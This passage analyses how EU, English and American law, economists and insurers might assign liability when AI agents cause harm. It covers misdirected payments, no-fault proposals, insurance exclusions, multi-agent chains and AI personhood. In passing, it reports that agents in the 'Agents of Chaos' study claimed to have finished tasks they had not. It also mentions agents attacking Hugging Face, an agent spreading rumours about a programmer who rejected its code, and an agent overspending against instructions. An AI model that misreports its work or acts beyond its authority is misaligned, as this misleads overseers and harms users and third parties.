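Suppose a firm's payment agent sends £100,000 of the firm's money to the wrong company, which spends it and closes. The agent's supplier charges £500 a month and caps its liability at twelve months' fees, or £6,000.

The firm cannot claim under the EU directive, because it is not a human being and its loss is purely financial. Even a sole trader could not recover a purely financial loss under the directive. The firm's claim therefore depends on the contract and on national law.

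In England, the firm would have to show that the supplier broke the contract or was negligent, and then challenge the cap. Courts reached different results in two older software cases. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a software error made a council set a local tax too low and lose more than £1 million. The courts refused to enforce the supplier's £100,000 cap, partly because the supplier had £50 million of insurance. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a cap of about £105,000 against a claim of more than £5 million, because two experienced businesses had negotiated the deal. A small firm that clicked "accept" on standard terms looks more like the council. But if American law governs the contract, the 1977 Act may not apply.

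| Harm | European Union | England |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's agent injures a patient | Maker pays if the agent was defective; the hospital's liability depends on national law | Hospital probably pays, then seeks a contribution from the developer |
| App injures a patient at home | Maker pays if the app was defective | Developer usually pays only if the patient proves negligence |
| Agent loses a firm's £100,000 | Directive does not apply; contract and national law decide | Supplier pays up to £6,000 if it is at fault and the cap is reasonable, and possibly everything if the cap is not |

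### Is existing law enough?

The taskforce thinks English law can deal with harm from AI by extending established principles case by case. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker, who belonged to its expert group, praises the taskforce's confidence that the courts can respond without hasty legislation. Herbosch takes a similar view and criticises scholars who assume that AI is uniquely disruptive and conclude that tort law cannot cope. Human decisions are imperfect too, and courts have long judged surgeons and drivers whose thoughts they could not inspect.

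Critics worry less about the principles than about how hard they are to use. Ashurst's *Digital Economy Soundbite* (2026) points to the difficulty of establishing fault in a "black box" system. English judges can draw inferences from missing records, but a claimant cannot know before suing whether they will. The EU's presumptions are more predictable, but they apply only to harms the directive covers.

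The cost of suing is a more basic obstacle. Wong doubts that an individual harmed by a chatbot's careless statement would find it worthwhile to sue OpenAI. For most English claims of up to £10,000, even the winner usually cannot recover lawyers' fees. Someone who lost £1,500 on a flight could spend more than that on an expert to examine the agent.

Long supply chains also leave some companies in what A&O Shearman call the "squeezed middle". In the invoice case, the property manager might have to repay the building's owner £100,000 and recover only £6,000 from the bookkeeping service. The service may recover little from the model's developer, which probably owes no duty outside its contract. The taskforce prefers contract, which works well for companies that can negotiate, but many in the middle accept standard terms.

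The law is least certain for the most autonomous agents. Pinsent Masons report that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system does without human input. But the taskforce also accepts that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable for more autonomous systems unless tort law develops further. *Clearer guidance needed on AI harms* (Cross, 2026) reports that in March 2026, after the draft statement, the Law Society, which represents solicitors, called for more clarity.

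The two sides partly answer different questions. The taskforce set out to explain how current law would apply, not to propose reforms. It is probably right that a court could decide most of these cases, but victims may not be able to afford to bring them. The clearest gap in protection is for home users injured by pure software, and it is also the easiest to close. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, announced in July 2025 that it would review the Consumer Protection Act, including its treatment of such software. Extending the Act to cover it would give home users protection close to the EU's, but the firm would still have to rely on its contract.

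## Proposals for dividing liability for agents

Existing law leaves some losses from AI agents with people who could have done little to prevent them, such as the traveller whose agent bought a $1,900 ticket. Lawyers and economists have proposed rules that would move many of these losses to someone else. They mostly agree that a person or company should pay, but disagree about whether that should be whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply, whoever ran the model or whoever was careless.

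### Whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

Economists call the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost the "least cost avoider". Herbosch (2025) argues in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that this is generally the developer, which chooses the training data, design and safeguards, and can spread their cost over all its customers through its prices.

Suppose one company develops and runs a payment agent. Each user faces a 1-in-1,000 chance per year that the agent will send $10,000 to the wrong account, so the expected loss is $10 per user. Confirming who owns each new account before the agent pays can prevent the error. The developer can automate this check for $1 per user, while a user who phones her suppliers to check spends $20 worth of time.

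The developer should add the check, because it spends $1 to prevent a $10 loss. The user should not phone her suppliers, because she would spend $20 to save $10. American courts can reach the same answer through the Learned Hand test, under which a party is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm. Under this test, only the developer is negligent for omitting its precaution.

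The answer changes if the developer's $1 pays only for a prompt, and the user must spend $20 on checking before she can answer it. Confirmation then costs $21 to prevent a $10 loss, so it isn't worth doing for everyone. The developer may add the prompt anyway, because it pays only $1 and can blame users who click "yes". A better design would show the prompt only for suspicious payments. If one user in ten saw it and it still caught every mistake, the average cost would be $1 + $2 = $3 per user.

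### How a disclaimer changes the developer's choice

With the automated check, the developer's decision depends on how much of the loss it would have to pay:

| Developer's liability | Its expected cost per user without the check | Does it pay $1 for the check? |
|---|---|---|
| Full | $10 | Yes |
| Capped at $120 | $0.12 | No |
| None, because of a disclaimer | $0 | No |

Any cap below $1,000 has this effect, because a 1-in-1,000 chance of paying $1,000 costs the developer $1 on average. The disclaimer doesn't make the user more careful, since checking still costs her more than the risk. As a result, nobody checks, and the developer saves $1 while users lose an average of $10 each.

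Competition may not solve this problem, because most users cannot measure the risk. A user who understood it would pay $2 more for an agent with the check, but a property manager who pays bills with somebody else's money has less reason to care. Makers of physical products once relied on similar disclaimers. According to Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, American courts threw those out as they adopted strict liability, but software companies still use them.

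Liability also loses its effect if the developer cannot pay for the harm. Suppose it has 100,000 users and $50 million in assets, and the 1-in-1,000 risk is that a faulty update misdirects $10,000 from every user at once. The expected loss is still $10 per user, or $1 million in total, and the check costs only $100,000. But the developer can lose no more than $50 million, so its expected cost is $50,000, and it saves money by skipping the check. If the update fails, users lose $1 billion and recover at most $500 each.

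A law requiring the developer to insure the full $1 billion could restore the incentive. The insurer would have to charge at least $1 million without the check, but could charge far less with the check if it could verify that the check worked.

These numbers are rarely available in real cases, and someone else may be able to take the cheapest precaution. In the PocketOS deletion, that precaution was probably Railway's undo window. Herbosch also worries that liability could discourage useful products. Today's imperfect autonomous cars may lead to safer ones later, but their makers can't charge today's buyers for that benefit. If makers have to pay for every accident now, they may release the technology too late. Herbosch thinks society should bear part of the risk in some cases.

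### Users who can judge the risk

Herbosch would also make users liable, to the extent they can make an informed decision about using the AI. A doctor who relies on a tool alone, knowing its error rate, should bear much of the responsibility, while a passenger in an autonomous car should bear little because they cannot judge its software. This fits the arithmetic above, because an expert may be able to check an answer for much less than $20.

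The principle depends on specific warnings, which Herbosch concedes may be hard to write for a complex system. A developer that gives only a vague warning should not be able to claim that it informed its users.

Other proposals would divide liability according to how much the agent does by itself. In a 2025 policy brief, the think tank interface proposed five levels of autonomy. Liability would stay largely with the user at the two lowest levels and move towards developers as the user's control declines. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) distinguishes three cases: a person uses the agent as a tool, a person and the agent plan together, or the agent drifts into harm on its own. Ordinary product law would continue to govern the first case.

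One difficulty is that users often choose the level of autonomy. A manager who switches off approval prompts after a specific warning has given up control, but giving up control is a poor reason to reduce her liability. A single task can also move from tool use to joint planning to drift within a few minutes, and the parties would then argue about when the harm began.

### No-fault liability for whoever runs the model

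After the attack on Hugging Face, the online essay *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposed that whoever runs a model should be liable for its actions as if they were their own. Anthropic would be liable when it runs Claude on Google's hardware, and Google would be liable when it runs Kimi, an open model from another company. Anyone else who runs an open model would also be liable, even a hobbyist at home, so a company could not escape liability by switching to open software.

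As a reader pointed out in a reply, one advantage over negligence is that companies would no longer have a reason to avoid tests that might produce evidence against them.

The essay would also apply the rule to crimes, and courts would ask whether the AI had the necessary intent. Most of the critical replies concern this part. One reader argued that if a dog bites someone, the owner should pay the medical bills but shouldn't be treated as having bitten the victim. Another pointed out that prosecutors rarely charge a company over a single crime by a junior employee. A third expected individuals to set up shell companies to run their models. That objection also applies to civil claims, because a shell company with no money can't compensate anyone.

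Even for civil claims, the company that runs the model may be the wrong one to hold liable. In the PocketOS case, that company was probably Anthropic or a cloud provider. If it had to pay for all the damage, Railway would have had less reason to add an undo window, and PocketOS would have had less reason to protect its passwords.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could hurt potential victims even if it reduces accidents, because it could greatly increase what they pay to insure against injury. Companies can pass the cost of their liability insurance on to customers through higher prices. If the rule prevents $5 of harm per customer but adds $8 to the price, a customer whose health insurance already covered the injury is worse off. The objection is weaker for bystanders, who do not buy the product, and for financial losses,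 which few people insure.

*Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) also opposes applying strict liability to every harm from AI, the way the law applies it to harm from dynamite. An agent that sorts receipts does not need the same rule as one that controls a power station.

### Improving negligence

Ryan Calo, a law professor, expects American courts to prefer negligence to strict liability, but he told Axios that negligence can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Anat Lior, also a law professor, thinks negligence will sometimes be easier to prove than it seems. If an autonomous car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the software.

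Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts should extend negligence in two ways. The first is to borrow the "malfunction doctrine" from product liability, which lets a victim rely on the failure itself as evidence of a defect. The second is to recognise a duty of care for economic or emotional harm when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. This duty could help Hugging Face, because hacking is a serious wrong when a person does it, but probably not the building's owner, because paying the wrong roofer is an ordinary mistake.

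*Operational Agency* offers courts a way to find evidence of human fault in a system's behaviour. It uses three features of the system as substitutes for things that courts look for in people:

| Feature of the system | What it stands in for | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| The goals it pursues | Intent | Did the service reward the agent for clearing bills quickly? |
| Its predictions | Foresight | Had the agent calculated that the two suppliers might be different? |
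| Its safety design | Reasonable care | Could the agent pay a new account without a check? |

Lawyers would then draw a graph connecting people, companies and AI systems to the harm, and use it to divide the fault. The graph can show that the bookkeeping service's missing check contributed to the payment, but experts could still disagree about whether the missing check accounts for 30% or 60% of the fault. Lawyers would also need good logs to draw the graph.

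There may be no single rule that is best for every harm. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation, depending on the setting. This flexibility would lead to more litigation about which rule applies, especially for an assistant that both reads medical records and pays bills.

### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

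Jordi Weinstock, Jonathan Zittrain and Joshua Joseph, who work at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, take their model from medieval English law on animals. That law regulated dangerous dogs through their owners, tolerated wild foxes and had wolves killed, according to Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*. The Harvard group sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and by whether someone holds them, in the sense of being able to control and answer for them. Weinstock gives examples in Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), and Farrar adds others:

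| | Someone answers for it | Nobody clearly answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| **Less dangerous** | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Fox: an agent that spread rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| **More dangerous** | Pit bull: a system that prioritises emergency patients | Wolf: an agent that empties people's crypto wallets |

Weinstock compares AI agents to dogs and their wild relatives. Dog owners pay for the harm their dogs do, whether the dog is a Pomeranian or a pit bull, though pit bull owners face closer regulation. Someone harmed by a fox or a wolf may have nobody to sue. Weinstock would therefore create incentives for agents to be "domesticated". For example, a bank's website could refuse any agent without the equivalent of a dog collar that identifies its owner.

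The dog analogy is useful because it separates danger from control. Weinstock recognises that access to money makes an agent much more dangerous, so the same model may be fairly harmless, like a Pomeranian, when it sorts receipts but dangerous, like a pit bull, when it pays bills. Regulators should therefore classify agents by use rather than by model.

But a dog usually has one owner, while the invoice agent has a developer, a deployer and a user, and the framework does not divide the loss among them. The framework may also make wolves seem more common than they are. Farrar describes the attack on Hugging Face as a version of the wolf scenario, but OpenAI soon identified the agents as its own, which makes them closer to escaped pit bulls. A real wolf has never had an owner, whereas somebody set up every agent or the agent that created it. The Harvard group worries that, after thousands of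 hand-offs, nobody will be able to find that person.

### Separate duties for provider, platform and account holder

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, consider agents that log in to their users' accounts with other companies. If the platform can ban such agents at will, it can protect its own business from competition. If the user can let any agent in, the platform and other people bear some of the risk. Zhang and Xu propose protecting an agent's access only after it has earned a certificate for security, record-keeping and respect for the user's instructions. They suggest this division of responsibility:

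| Party | Main responsibilities |
|---|---|
| Agent provider | Actions outside the user's instructions, unsafe automation, privacy breaches, missing logs, misleading claims about compliance |
| Platform | Excluding certified agents arbitrarily, refusing valid credentials, failing to give reasons, careless security |
| Account holder | Fraudulent instructions, unlawful use, knowingly overriding required warnings |
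| Certifier | Grossly negligent or corrupt reviews, failing to update its standards |

Under Zhang and Xu's division, the provider of the agent that spent $1,900 instead of $300 would owe the traveller compensation. Citi's terms do nearly the opposite, making the customer responsible even when an agent ignores her instructions. Zhang and Xu would also require separate confirmation before actions such as transferring money irreversibly or deleting important data.

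The division is less clear when an agent follows its instructions but still chooses badly, for example by booking a poor hotel within the budget. "Agent provider" can also cover several companies, so the developer and the deployer would still have to divide that share. The scheme also relies on honest certifiers. A platform knows its own risks best, but if it certifies agents, it can fail a rival's agent for commercial reasons.

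### What insurers will cover

A rule that makes a company liable helps victims only if the company can pay, which often depends on insurance. Many American businesses have commercial general liability insurance, which covers them when they injure someone, damage property or commit certain other wrongs such as libel. Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard wording for insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, reports Verisk's descriptions:

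| Form | Type of cover | Harm from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes libel |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

The definition in Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) includes any system that is trained on data and can "create content or responses", so it covers practically every agent built on a language model. A clinic whose policy includes form CG 40 47 could lose cover for injuries its agent causes to patients. The exclusions matter less for the invoice case, because general liability insurance normally doesn't cover purely financial losses.

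*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in August 2026. Some insurers go further than Verisk. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, by the insurance agents' trade group Big "I", quotes an "absolute" exclusion from the insurer Berkley that applies to any use of AI by anyone.

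Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that cyber insurers have mostly kept their cover and clarified the wording. But a typical cyber policy pays after a security event such as a break-in. If a company gives an agent access to its network and the agent exposes customers' data, there may be no attacker and no unauthorised access. Some insurers may conclude that a costly decision by an agent working as designed is not a cyber event.

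Specialist policies cover some of what remains. Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL insure against poor AI performance or false output, and Cowbell introduced a policy in November for small firms' liability for AI agents (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). Testudo planned to cover third parties' financial losses from AI errors, but only for companies that use another firm's AI. Testudo would not yet insure developers or companies that customise models, according to Big "I".

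Several proposals would make insurance compulsory. Zhang and Xu suggest that providers of high-risk agents may have to buy insurance or post a bond before getting a certificate. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* prefers mandatory insurance to certification by organisations that developers choose and pay. An insurer that approves a dangerous agent may have to pay for the damage, whereas a certifier loses business if it fails too many customers. Connecticut is trying out such certifiers, whose approval would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

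Insurers can play that role only if they can estimate the risk, and Claims Journal reports that they have little data on past claims. They also fear that one faulty model could cause losses at many companies at once, as in the $1 billion example. Doctronic found malpractice cover for its AI, but where no insurer sells cover, a law requiring it would amount to a ban. For the largest risks, *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money in advance and receive interest, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. These bonds could draw on far more capital than one insurer has, although investors would face the same lack of data.

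### Agents that hire other agents

Most of these rules assume the victim can identify the developer, the deployer and the user. That becomes difficult when one agent divides a task among agents from other companies. Suppose the bookkeeping service's agent sends an invoice to Company Y's agent, which extracts the supplier's name, and then to Company Z's agent, which finds the matching bank account. Y's agent shortens "Hill Roofing North" to "Hill Roofing", Z's agent correctly finds Hill Roofing's account, and the money goes to the wrong firm. The service's agent picked Y and Z during the task, so no person chose them.

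In a 2026 post on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, Anita Srinivasan explains why existing rules fit this case badly. Product law assumes that a manufacturer chooses its components in advance, but here software assembled the product while running. An employer-style rule requires somebody to have authorised the act, and the service may not know that Y and Z took part. California's AB 316 prevents all three companies from blaming the AI's autonomy, but does not divide the loss among them.

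Courts could divide it if they knew what happened at each hand-off. Anita Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record of which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. For the invoice, useful records would show:

| Record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Verified identity and version of each agent | That Y's agent read the invoice, and which version a court should test |
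| Exact input and output at each hand-off | That "North" disappeared at Y, before Z searched for the account |
| Permissions and their source | Whether anyone had allowed the agents to pay a new account |
| Warnings and approvals | Whether Z reported a doubtful match and the service's agent ignored it |
| The bank's own record | Where the money went, whatever the agents reported |

A payment mandate would supply only part of this, because it records what the user authorised and not how the agents divided the work.

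The records should not depend on the agents' own reports. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents with email accounts and computer access misbehave. Several agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed they had not. The researchers also found that people could impersonate an agent's owner, so a displayed name is weak evidence of who gave an order.

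Even with perfect records, a rule is needed to decide who pays. Anita Srinivasan lists joint and several liability, division by fault, and a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. The presumption seems best for victims, who would know whom to sue first. The developer can keep the logs, restrict its agent to approved partners and recover money from Y afterwards. But if Y is a much larger company whose contract disclaims liability, a small developer might have to pay for Y's mistake.

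### Should an agent be a legal person?

If nobody can find the people behind an agent, the law could let victims sue the agent itself. Weinstock compares this to incorporating a company. Roman law took a different approach to enslaved people, who were not legal persons but could do business with a fund called a *peculium*. *Operational Agency* explains that creditors could sue the master up to the fund's value, or for the full debt if the master had ordered the transaction.

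Legal status does not by itself give an agent any money. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan's argument that legal status would also not provide a representative or a way to stop the agent. Companies, temples and rivers that are legal persons act through humans whom a court can question and replace. Rajagopalan would instead borrow from the rules for ships, aircraft and drones, and require registration, verified identity, proof of ability to pay, traceable records and a way to suspend the agent.

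Personhood could even leave victims worse off. A company's shareholders normally don't have to pay its debts, and the Future of Life Institute describes a similar arrangement in which an AI's owners would be liable only in limited circumstances. If the bookkeeping service could turn its agent into a separate legal person whose only assets were $1,000, the building's owner might win a $100,000 judgment and collect only $1,000. Idaho and Utah have already passed laws against granting AI personhood.

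Legislators could prevent this by requiring every such agent to carry $100,000 of insurance. The owner would then get paid, but a law could require the bookkeeping service to carry the same insurance without making its agent a legal person.
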